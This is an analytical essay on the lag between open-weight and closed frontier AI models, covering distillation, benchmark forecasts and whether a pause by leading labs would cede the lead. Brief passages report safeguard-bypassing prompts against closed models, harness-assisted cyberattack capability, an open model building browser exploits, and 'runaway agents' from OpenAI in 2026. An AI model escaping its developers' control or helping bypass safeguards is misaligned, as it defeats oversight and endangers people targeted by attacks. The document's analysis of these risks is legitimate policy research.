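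The companies that the committees name as sources of documents are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three are American businesses that the committees questioned about adopting Chinese models. They are well placed to describe how widely Americans use those models, but not how Chinese developers trained them. The committees also drew on classified briefings and talks with frontier developers, which outsiders can't check. So the report adds official support for the claim that distillation happened on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence for how much progress came from distillation.

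According to the same finding, American firms help supply the data Chinese developers train on. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) likewise list practice environments bought from American suppliers among the American sources of Chinese capability.

Specialists disagree about how much distillation matters. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models, above all for step-by-step reasoning. Lambert doubts that it is crucial and thinks it is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* adds that American developers buy the same kind of data from human experts, and that China has plenty of experts who could supply it, though at a higher price. Interconnected's *Why do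 some Chinese AI labs distill?* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers without a large technology company's data.

The most direct evidence is the delay of Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which was planned for November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that at least one leading open-weight developer relied on distillation enough that losing it delayed a release. It also fits Interconnected's view, because Z.ai is an independent developer and a late model is a setback rather than a halt.

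### What distillation fails to transfer

Kimi K3 did much worse on the British and American governments' cyber tests than on general ones. The Decoder suggests that this is because distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can't pass on abilities those answers don't show. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a dataset collected from Claude would contain few responses to such requests. The testers switched off the American models' filters and so measured abilities that distillation could hardly have passed on.

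Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable in particular. The dates make this doubtful for Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 38 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 through distillation, though it could help later models. The Decoder's explanation doesn't depend on Fable, since Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models.

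A simpler possibility is that Moonshot put little effort into cyber skills. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's cyber skills by further training an existing base model, so a developer can apparently build them despite Anthropic's filters. The filters may still explain why Kimi K3 did not gain them along with its other abilities.

A White House memorandum of 23 April claimed more broadly that models distilled without permission match the originals on selected tests but not in overall performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had recently stopped being consistently true, and gives GLM-5.1's cyber skills as a counterexample. Both could be right, because a distilled model starts with the original's weaknesses and some of its own, but reinforcement learning can then make it better than the original in the fields its developer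 works on hardest.

Lambert reports that developers of fully open models have struggled to switch to stronger teacher models, and that a smaller, less obvious teacher often works better. This limits what developers gain from access to the newest closed model.

### Whether the savings add up to tenfold

By the earlier calculation, the six-month ECI lag of early 2026 corresponds to an effective compute gap of about fourfold, not tenfold. The means of catching up would then provide a combined factor of 2.4, less than the "several times" Ho guessed for distillation alone. On the same assumptions, a threefold saving would shorten the lag by four to five months.

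How much these methods help depends heavily on the true gap in training compute, which could be anywhere from twofold to twentyfold in late 2026. If the gap were twentyfold, open-weight developers would be getting almost five times as much out of each operation as closed ones. If it were twofold, they would be getting less.

Ho's conclusion that these methods don't close the gap is better supported. Llama 3.1-405B came closest of any open-weight model to leading the ECI, in the summer of 2024, and its developer, Meta, had plenty of compute. Developers with a tenth of the compute have come close on some tests but have never led the index.

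### What changed in 2026

Washington's first moves were against distillation. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*). But in late June Osmonbekov (2026) reported that export controls still didn't cover unauthorised distillation, so prevention was mostly up to the companies. Anthropic built detectors for suspicious traffic, tightened identity checks on the types of account that distillers used most, and shared warning signs with other developers and cloud companies. It was also working to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models.

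Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese developers were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. Lambert had predicted in February that stopping distillation would be far harder than stopping shipments of chips.

Restricting access to a model is a surer defence, because rivals can't distil a model without access to it. Anthropic did this for 63 days with Claude Mythos Preview, giving up sales in the meantime. Such a restriction delays distillers by about as long as it lasts, unless a partner with access leaks the model. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling access to outside programmers altogether.

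On 19 November a US Commerce Department rule extended the chip controls to overseas data centres. Chinese companies now face licensing requirements aimed at their use of large numbers of advanced American chips abroad. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times.

A week later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would be only two months more than their average lag behind American models since 2023, which Epoch AI puts at seven months, with a range from 4 to 14. Moonshot's own fears imply a similar lag. If its models continued to arrive about three months behind, but each held the open record for twelve months instead of six, the average lag would rise from six months to nine, assuming no other developer set a record in between.

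Some of the apparent widening comes from changes to the tests. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on the old version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and twelfth on a revised one, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. The revision added harder engineering and research tasks and more unpublished questions. 祁, who runs an AI business in China, thinks the new tests expose a real gap that the old ones hid, and blames it on American companies' efforts to stop their capabilities from spreading and their growing use of AI to improve AI. Ho had said that using AI to improve AI could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same, because the leaders can run more of the best models on their own research.

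### Who decides to publish

The lag also depends on whether strong developers publish their weights. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. If Moonshot had kept it closed, the best open-weight model might have been Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind. Without Ergo as well, it could have been Kimi K3, with a lag of 224 days, though a model such as GLM-5.4 might have taken the lead instead. The two companies' decisions to publish could therefore have shortened the lag by more than four months, without any change in what developers knew how to build.

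Developers change their minds about whether to release open models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta later discussed abandoning the open release of its largest Llama 4 model, and by April 2026 it reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Baidu moved from closed to open models in 2025 and gave DeepSeek's success as a reason.

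Since mid-2024, Alibaba has released the weights of most of its models but kept its best ones closed. Ho saw signs in early 2026 that it was moving further toward closed models, but in July it promised to release Qwen3.8's weights. A closed Alibaba model can narrow China's gap with the United States without reducing the open-weight lag.

Safety concerns and politics can also delay or prevent a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation, which added two weeks to its measured lag. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. It also notes that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

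The American releases of late 2026 make the supply of open weights less dependent on China. Amazon and Meta aren't short of compute, so Ho's tenfold handicap doesn't apply to them. Smaller American developers still rely on Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on them. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently but used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage of training. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of GPT or Claude. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, some American open-weight developers would also lose a source of training text.

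## Estimating how soon open models would reach a frozen frontier

If the leading closed developers had stopped improving their models in early December 2026, open-weight models would probably have needed seven to ten months to match Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on sale. Matching the leaders' unreleased models might have taken another four months. Both estimates are well above the backward-looking lag of 93 days. They are rough because no such pause has happened. In two past episodes that partly resemble one, though, the same method would have been off by about two months.

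### The procedure

The estimate takes six steps:

1. Decide who pauses. Everyone else who publishes weights is a follower.
2. Fix the frozen level, using either the leaders' public models or their internal ones.
3. Choose a measure, such as the ECI or a cyber index.
4. Find the gap on that measure between the frozen level and the best open-weight model.
5. Choose a speed for the followers, which may differ from the leaders' speed.
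6. Calculate the time, then vary the inputs and state a range.

Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pause, leaving the Chinese open-weight developers and companies such as Amazon, Meta and Mistral as the followers. If Google didn't pause, it could soon move the frontier itself. Epoch AI scored Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and a Google model that scored above Fable 5.2's 174 would set a new frontier.

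The public frontier is at 174 ECI points, but the internal frontier can only be guessed. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model of that class, and closed models usually gain about four points in that time. Fable 5.2 set the latest public record, five points above the previous one. If the leading labs have an unreleased model that is another five points better, the frozen frontier is at 179.

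The choice of measure matters most for cyberattack skills. Fable and Mythos are still one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so 174 can represent both on general tests. On cyber tests, however, open models would have to match Mythos.

### Dividing the score gap by speed

The simplest calculation divides the gap G, in points, by the followers' speed v, in points per year:

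t = G / v.

Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points in early 2026, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If open models improve by 14 points a year, they would reach a frozen frontier in about seven months. With a 13-point gap, they would take about 11 months. These estimates illustrate the method, and the inputs need checking.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's rank on other indexes suggests a current gap of 5 to 12 points, as estimated earlier. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Fable 5.1, whose ECI score of 166 would make the gap eight points. Even an eight-point gap would mean that Moonshot had gained almost nine points in the 100 days after Kimi K3, more than twice its usual pace, so a gap of 8 to 12 points is more likely than a smaller one.

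The closed frontier's trend of 14 points a year also fits open-weight models. On the scores Epoch AI published in September, the open-weight record rose from 129.0 with Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024 to 157.3 with Kimi K3 two years later, or 14 points a year. Measured from July 2025, the rate was about 12 points a year, and from December 2025 it was almost 17. In July, scaling01 fitted separate lines to individual developers and got 13.8 points a year for Moonshot and 16.2 for Z.ai. A reasonable range is therefore 12 to 17 points a year.

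| Gap in ECI points | Months at 12 a year | Months at 14 a year | Months at 17 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Kimi's rank on the Intelligence Index) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 (level with Fable 5.1) | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 12 (level with Fable 5) | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 13 (8, plus 5 for unreleased models) | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 17 (12, plus 5 for unreleased models) | 17 | 15 | 12 |

A straight-line estimate also leaves out the wait for the next release. Moonshot's last four flagships arrived 83, 98 and 100 days apart. If the line crosses the frozen level at a random moment between two releases, the first model to reach that level arrives about six weeks later on average. The wait is shorter if several developers are close to that level, because any of them could reach it first.

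### Using effective compute

The second calculation looks at what followers would need to build an equally capable model. Let R be their shortfall in effective compute, the number of times more they would need to reach the frozen level. Suppose better methods multiply what they get from each operation by *a* every year, and their supply of compute grows by a factor of *b*. Their effective compute then grows by a factor of *ab* a year. They catch up when (*ab*)^*t* = R, so

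t = ln R / (ln *a* + ln *b*).

For example, with R = 10 and the sixfold yearly gain from better methods discussed earlier, the formula gives the same 15 months as before if the followers' compute doesn't grow (*b* = 1). If their compute triples every year, they need about 10 months.

R is not the ratio of raw compute. With effective compute as A × C, as before, and with L for leaders and F for followers,

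R = (A_L × C_L) / (A_F × C_F).

R equals the raw compute ratio only if the two sides' methods are equally efficient. Distillation lowers R, perhaps severalfold, Epoch AI guesses. Unpublished methods at the leading companies raise it. If the leaders have ten times the compute, distillation cuts the compute followers need by a factor of three, and the leaders' unpublished methods make their compute twice as effective, then R is 10 × 2 / 3, or about seven.

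None of those three numbers is well known, so it is safer to estimate R from test scores. Suppose closed developers' effective compute grew 18-fold a year (sixfold from methods, threefold from compute) while their ECI scores rose 14 points a year. Each point then corresponds to about 1.23 times as much effective compute, so R is about 5 for a gap of 8 points and about 12 for a gap of 12. The two calculations can't confirm each other, because if R comes from the scores and followers' effective compute also grows 18-fold a year, the second formula gives exactly the same answer as the first. The second formula is useful for showing what happens when methods or compute grow more slowly.

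| R | *a* = 6, *b* = 3 | *a* = 6, *b* = 1 | *a* = 3, *b* = 3 | *a* = 3, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 months | 11 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 15 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| 20 | 12 months | 20 months | 16 months | 33 months |

A fair starting value for *b* is about 2.5. Epoch AI reported in November that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the computing capacity of followers who kept a constant share of the new chips would grow at about that rate. Chinese followers may grow more slowly. About 10% of global AI compute has gone to China since 2022, against 72% to the United States, and the US rule of November on overseas data centres could lower *b* towards 1 for companies that depend on rented chips.

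### Published forecasts

The closest published forecast, by scaling01 in July 2026, estimates when Chinese models, rather than open-weight ones, would match Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's own version of the index and got about 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The trend line through the record-setting Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting only the uncertainty in the trend line, the date could fall between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027, or 8.7 to 14.4 months after the announcement. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach 161 sooner, in the last days of December 2026.

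The same analysis gives a backward-looking gap of 6.1 months from its trend lines, a little over half the forward-looking figure. Those lines never cross, so open models would not catch up if both trends continued, but they would reach a frozen frontier in under a year if their own trend held.

The other forecast is about cyberattacks. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models on finding software weaknesses and breaking into networks. Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only one to complete a full attack unaided. Grok 4.5 followed with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. According to *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), an early September report from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, Booz Allen expects most of the other 17 to reach Mythos's level within six months. That would be by about March 2027, close to scaling01's date.

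The six-month figure seems to be a judgement rather than a calculation, and the 17 models include closed American ones. Booz Allen also sells cyber defence, so it gains if customers expect the threat to spread quickly. Its report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), is more useful for showing that the software around a model can make up for the model's weakness. Claude Sonnet scored only 13 alone, but with an attack harness, a program that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on course, it performed comparably to Mythos. *The Offensive Frontier* therefore argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk. If so, open-weight models could support attacks at the frozen frontier's level before they match the paused models.

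### The year after GPT-4

Nobody has tested these formulas on a real pause, but the closed frontier barely moved for about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 has an ECI score of 126.2 in Epoch AI's September data. Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points after 352 days, and a new version of GPT-4 Turbo beat it by 1.4 points after 392 days.

The best open-weight model with an ECI score in March 2023 was Meta's LLaMA-65B, whose weights had leaked after Meta shared them with researchers. It scored 109.7, which was 16.5 points behind GPT-4. At 14 points a year, open-weight models should have closed that gap in 14 months. Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-4 in July 2024, after 16 months. The prediction was fairly close, given that the yearly rate was measured mostly on later models. However, LLaMA-65B's interval runs from 102 to 114, so the prediction could be anywhere from 10 to 21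 months.

Non-reasoning closed models gained six points a year, and assuming that open-weight models would improve at the same rate would have given a much too long estimate of 33 months to close the gap. Open-weight developers could improve their models more than twice as fast as the frontier because they started far behind a level that others had already shown to be possible.

The backward-looking lag would also have underestimated the catch-up time in July 2023. On 20 July, Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a further-trained version of Llama 2 that scored 116.8. The first closed model in Epoch AI's data to reach that score was GPT-4, released 128 days earlier, so open-weight models were about four months behind by this measure. They needed another 12 months to match GPT-4. GPT-4 scored so far above earlier models that an open model could beat all of them and still have most of the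 gap to GPT-4 left to close.

The effective-compute formula is less accurate. With a sixfold yearly gain from better methods, it gives a catch-up time of 20 months for a developer using a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. DeepSeek-V2 used about that much and came within two points of GPT-4 after 14 months. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with almost twice GPT-4's compute. Open-weight developers came close to GPT-4 within three months of each other using very different amounts of compute, which suggests that followers would have more than one way to catch up during a freeze.

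This was not a real pause, because OpenAI kept selling GPT-4, which let rivals study it and train on its answers, and closed developers continued their research. The frontier may also have moved more than the ECI shows, since the index doesn't distinguish well between models from 2023.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a partial test of what happens when other developers can't use the model they are trying to match. Whether an open-weight model has matched it depends on the measure.

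An open-weight model has probably already matched Mythos Preview on general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5's ECI score of 162.5 is slightly above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. If the indexes agree about these models, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by 4 November, 211 days (seven months) after the announcement and just over eight months after the early internal version of 24 February. GLM-5.3 could conceivably have matched it sooner, which would make both intervals shorter.

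Seven months is quicker than scaling01 forecast. The forecast used a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's later figure of 157.3 would have brought the date forward somewhat, but not as far as November. Kimi K3.1 Pro does not yet have a proper ECI score, and one could show that Moonshot had not reached 161.

How soon open models catch up on cyberattack skills depends on the test. Kimi K3's one success on The Last Ones came within four months of Mythos Preview's announcement. But on the cyber index that Barry used, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by October, more than six months after the announcement.

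Kimi K3.1 Pro may not have changed this. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. A developer can therefore match the frontier in general but choose not to in one field, and that choice can't be predicted from a trend line. An open-weight model can still be dangerous without matching Mythos Preview. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked them out from security patches that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding unknown weaknesses.

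The table compares the score-gap formula with both episodes on the ECI scale.

| | GPT-4 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Level to match | 126.2 | about 161 |
| Best open-weight model at the time | LLaMA-65B, 109.7 | GLM-5.1, 150.9 |
| Predicted time at 14 points a year | 14 months | 9 months |
| Actual time | 16 months | about 7 months (general ability) |

The prediction was two months too short in one case and two months too long in the other. Two cases are too few to establish a margin of error, but they give no sign that the method is badly biased.

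Mythos Preview is weak evidence about the effect of withholding a model, though. GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 and has about the same general ability, went on sale 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Fable 5 followed in June, so the public could use a version of Anthropic's strongest class of model for 148 of the 211 days an open-weight model took to catch up. The restriction kept only cyber skills out of followers' reach, and catching up on those has taken longer.

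### Three ways a pause could go

A real pause would affect the followers as well as the leaders. The table applies the effective-compute formula to three possibilities, with R between 5 and 12 for Kimi's current gap of 8 to 12 points. The values of *a* and *b* are guesses meant to show the direction and rough size of each effect.

| What happens during the pause | *a* | *b* | Months to match Fable 5.2 |
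|---|---|---|---|
| Paused models stay on sale | 6 | 2.5 | 7–11 |
| Leaders withdraw them and release no new methods | 3 | 2.5 | 10–15 |
| Staff, customers and chips move to followers | 6 | 10 | 5–7 |

If the paused models stayed on sale, trailing developers could spend months collecting answers from them, finding out where their own models fell short and concentrating on those weaknesses. This is close to how they work already, and the measured gap includes their gains from distillation. The last part of the gap might take the longest to close, because distillation can't replace the reinforcement learning that each developer has to do for itself. The leaders could also use the pause to get better at detecting distillers.

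If the closed models were withdrawn, followers could no longer train on new answers from them, and if research halted, there would be no new ideas to copy. Followers would still have the answers they had saved and would know that the frozen level was possible, but their methods would improve more slowly. By the simple model of research compute described earlier, having a tenth of the leaders' research compute would reduce a sixfold yearly gain to 1.9-fold. The table uses threefold because followers also learn from one another. At 1.9-fold, the wait would be 13 to 19 months. It would be longer still if followers' next models depended on new data from the closed ones. If losing that data tripled R, the 10 to 15 months in the table would become 16 to 21.

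This case is harsher than Mythos Preview because all the leaders would have to withdraw every model near the frontier. A company that did so would give up most of its income. It could compromise by continuing to sell older models, which would leave followers with a somewhat weaker teacher model.

The estimated catch-up time is shortest if the paused leaders' resources move to followers outside the pause. A follower with a tenth of a leader's compute would have about ten times as much as before if it took over the leader's idle chips. Researchers who moved to keep working on stronger models would bring the leaders' unpublished methods, which would lower R at once instead of gradually. Followers would also gain revenue from customers who wanted better models.

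Even then, followers would have to get the methods working and then train a model, which takes three months in the earlier example. An estimate much under five months would therefore be right only if a follower already had a suitable training run under way. Export controls would keep many of the idle chips away from Chinese developers, so American companies would be the most likely to get them. Those companies might keep their new models closed, and one of these models could pass the frozen frontier while open-weight models were still months from reaching it.

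### What the estimate depends on most

The followers' speed affects the wait most. With R at 12, lowering *b* from 2.5 to 1 lengthens the wait from 11 months to almost 17, and halving *a* lengthens it to 15. Both *a* and *b* depend on decisions that governments and companies have yet to make about chips and access to the paused models, so better testing would not settle their values.

The next source of uncertainty is the level at which the frontier is frozen. Adding five points for unreleased models lengthens the wait by about four months in the middle case. The leading developers could easily reduce this uncertainty by reporting their internal scores when they stopped. scaling01 thinks that American developers' longer safety testing could add about a month to the real gap, and suspects that in July they were also holding back much larger models. Uncertainty about Kimi's ECI score could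 change the estimate by three or four months, and Epoch AI could remove most of that uncertainty by testing the model.

The 93-day lag of early December probably underestimates how long open models would take to catch up with a frozen frontier. The lag depends on how fast closed models had been improving, which was unusually fast, while the catch-up time would depend on how fast open models improve. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, the closed frontier rose 11.5 ECI points in 153 days, a rate of 27 points a year and almost twice the trend. Three months of progress at that rate is about seven points, which open models improving at 14 points a year would need six months to cover.

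If followers had sped up just as much, they would close an eight-point gap in three and a half months, close to the measured lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro's large gain over Kimi K3 hints that they might have sped up that much. But K3.1 Pro is a single release without an ECI score, and the company behind it expects its releases to slow if it loses its overseas chips.

The lag was also measured while the leading labs kept releasing models that other developers could learn from. Between Moonshot's releases of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Anthropic and OpenAI released several stronger models, any of which Moonshot could have used as a source of training data or ideas. During a pause, there would be no new ones.

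## Whether a pause by the leaders alone would give away their lead

Critics of a pause say it would hand the lead in AI to whoever kept going. In early December 2026, open-weight models were probably 8 to 12 ECI points behind the leading closed models, and they gain about 3.5 points every three months. If the leading closed developers had stopped then, open-weight models would probably have caught up in seven to ten months. A shorter pause would have shrunk the lead without ending it. A pause of a year or more would probably have ended it unless the followers also slowed down, and it is hard to know whether they would have.

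### The argument against pausing alone

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed frontier.
2. Their developers would keep up their pace without a leader to follow.
3. An open-weight model that matched the frontier on tests would have the same dangerous abilities.
4. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
5. A pause therefore buys a few months, after which someone else is ahead and anyone can download the abilities that worried the leaders.

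*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage" and agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI, wins. It criticizes the plan for slower AI development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out days earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). But Amodei also opposes a full stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

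Both are mainly worried about China, so they would object just as much to a Chinese company taking the lead with a closed model.

The first premise is the best supported. Measured lags range from about two to ten months, and even the longest is short compared with the time many advocates of a slowdown want.

### Whether followers would pass a frozen frontier

No open-weight model has yet taken a clear lead on a broad index, although some have led on single benchmarks.

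The frontier has always moved before followers reached it, so this record doesn't show that they would stop at a frozen one. The year after GPT-4 comes closest to a test. When Llama 3.1-405B caught up, it scored almost three ECI points higher than GPT-4. It didn't stop at GPT-4's level, although by then better closed models had shown that more was possible.

A better reason to expect followers to slow down is that they may rely on distilling the leaders' models. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) says that Chinese developers have stayed close through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. If distillation matters that much, followers would slow down once they had learned what they could from the paused models. Anthropic uses the claim to argue for tighter controls, but it also weakens the case that a pause would quickly give the lead away.

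Chinese developers may also have less interest in leading than American critics assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from late 2025, describes China's strategy as "fast follow", in which China accepts models one or two years behind and tries to win by using AI widely in robots, drones and factories. A country with that plan has little reason to spend heavily on pushing past the frontier. But the description rests mostly on private conversations, and it predates Kimi K3. Chinese companies might well change their minds if they caught up with the leaders.

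The counterargument is that followers don't need a leader, because they have their own research, a growing supply of chips, and are starting to have AI that can help. Import AI describes two demonstrations Moonshot published with Kimi K3. In one, the model wrote a compiler for graphics chips that matched or beat established tools on some tests. In the other, it spent 48 hours designing a chip to run a small AI model, without human help. Moonshot didn't say it had used any of this to train Kimi K3, but later models might help build their successors.

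In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If their models are equally good, this makes the American developer's research about 1.9 times as fast. Even at roughly half the American speed, the Chinese developer could pass a company that had stopped.

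If followers closed a gap of ten points in about nine months and then continued at half their usual pace, after 18 months in total they would be five or six points past the frozen frontier. That is about as far as Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of the previous record. The half-speed assumption is a guess, but followers would have to almost completely stop improving to stay level with the frontier. So if only the leaders paused for a long time, someone would most likely pass the frontier, though more slowly than they approached it.

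### Whether equal scores mean equal danger

Open-weight models often do better on tests than in practice. Jack Clark suspects in Import AI that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks at the expense of some general ability. The longer lags on private tests and long cyber tasks also suggest that popular benchmarks overstate what open-weight models can do. If so, an open-weight model could match the frontier's ECI score while still being months behind in practice, and the paused leaders would keep their real lead for longer than the scores suggested.

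But an attacker can use a weaker model if it is good enough and doesn't refuse to help. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the tasks on cyberattacks or on biology that could help make weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk, The Next Web reported.

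Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web also reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that reliably bypassed the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of closed models can at least fix such weaknesses for all users at once.

Inflated test scores weaken the claim that followers would soon take the lead, but they have much less bearing on whether people could soon misuse open-weight models, because some kinds of misuse are possible with models well below the frontier.

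### Whether developers would publish the weights

Nobody seriously disputes that published weights are out for good. The doubt is whether developers will keep publishing their strongest models.

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models closed instead of releasing them openly. Moonshot has since published the weights of two flagship models. Politics also mostly favoured publication. Xi Jinping has backed open weights, according to The Next Web. After Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed an appeal urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that didn't sign, though Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban.

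A pause could change the incentives of the companies that trail. A trailing company has good reason to give its model away, because few customers would pay much for a second-best model. Once it had the best model in the world, it could charge for it. Some followers would probably then keep their models closed, as Alibaba already does with its strongest ones.

That would solve only half of the problem. If a developer kept its model closed, it wouldn't make the model's new abilities available to everyone, but it would still have taken the lead.

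### What losing the lead would cost

Even if a follower's model scored higher than the leaders' models, the consequences would depend on what it was better at and how long it stayed ahead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei never shows how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances.

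Parrack thinks that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that its lead of a few months in research matters less. A country that gave up part of its research lead could use the chips to win it back later. In the meantime, it could run far more copies of its models. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, America would have 8.5 units left for every half unit that China had, or 17 times as much. (This counts the matching effort once. If three American companies each matched it, the ratio would be 15.)

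The argument is stronger for the United States as a whole than for the companies that pause, because their unused chips could end up with American rivals. A lead in chips also can't undo the publication of a dangerous model. Parrack replies that the country could run several AI defenders for every AI attacker, but that helps only those who can get the defenders working in time.

Parrack also questions how much of a research lead there is to lose. Whether or not anyone pauses, a rival can suddenly erase the lead by distilling a model, stealing its weights or copying the methods behind it. Parrack therefore wants companies to use a slowdown to protect themselves against spies, and cites a RAND study that found the companies were not on track to withstand an attack by a state.

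### The lag as preparation time

The same few months look more useful to defenders. AISI put the lag at four to seven months for cyberattack skills and calls it "a preparation time". The British government's cyber security agency advises organisations to improve their basic security and adopt AI tools for defence.

A few months can be enough for a well-organised software project. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. But users also have to install the updates, and Papadatos points out that a hospital can't adapt in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

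Amodei argues that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years even in the best case (The Decoder). If he is right, a lag of seven to ten months would help, but it would be much too short to build those defences.

A pause would help cyber defence at first, but could later leave it worse off than if nobody had paused. While the leaders keep releasing models, defenders have to start preparing for a new level of attack every few months, often before they have finished preparing for the last one. During a pause, they could concentrate on a single level until followers passed the frozen frontier. If the followers then published the weights of each better model, defenders would get new abilities on the same day as attackers and would have no time to prepare.

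Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face, the site that hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help fight off OpenAI's runaway agents in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. The Next Web reports that Papadatos calls this overstated.

### How much lead a careful developer could spend

A company that is ahead can slow down to work on safety and still be first. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans for keeping AI from working against its developers' intentions, sorted by how much time each would have. In Plan C, one leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands much of the remaining work to AI. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and lasts about ten years.

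The lead in Plan C is measured against the nearest competitor, which is rarely an open-weight developer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the best model from another closed developer was five ECI points behind, or about four months at the usual pace. Open-weight models were probably at least eight points behind. If one company paused alone, a closed rival would overtake it first, so the lag of open-weight models limits how long a pause could last without losing the lead only if all the leaders pause.

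Slowing down instead of stopping wouldn't give the leaders more time in total. Let both sides normally gain *v* points a year, let *G* be the gap, and suppose that the leaders slow to a fraction *f* of their usual speed. The gap then closes at (1 − *f*)*v* points a year and lasts *G* / ((1 − *f*)*v*) years. Over that time, the leaders fall behind their own earlier schedule by

delay = (1 − *f*) × *G* / ((1 − *f*)*v*) = *G* / *v*.

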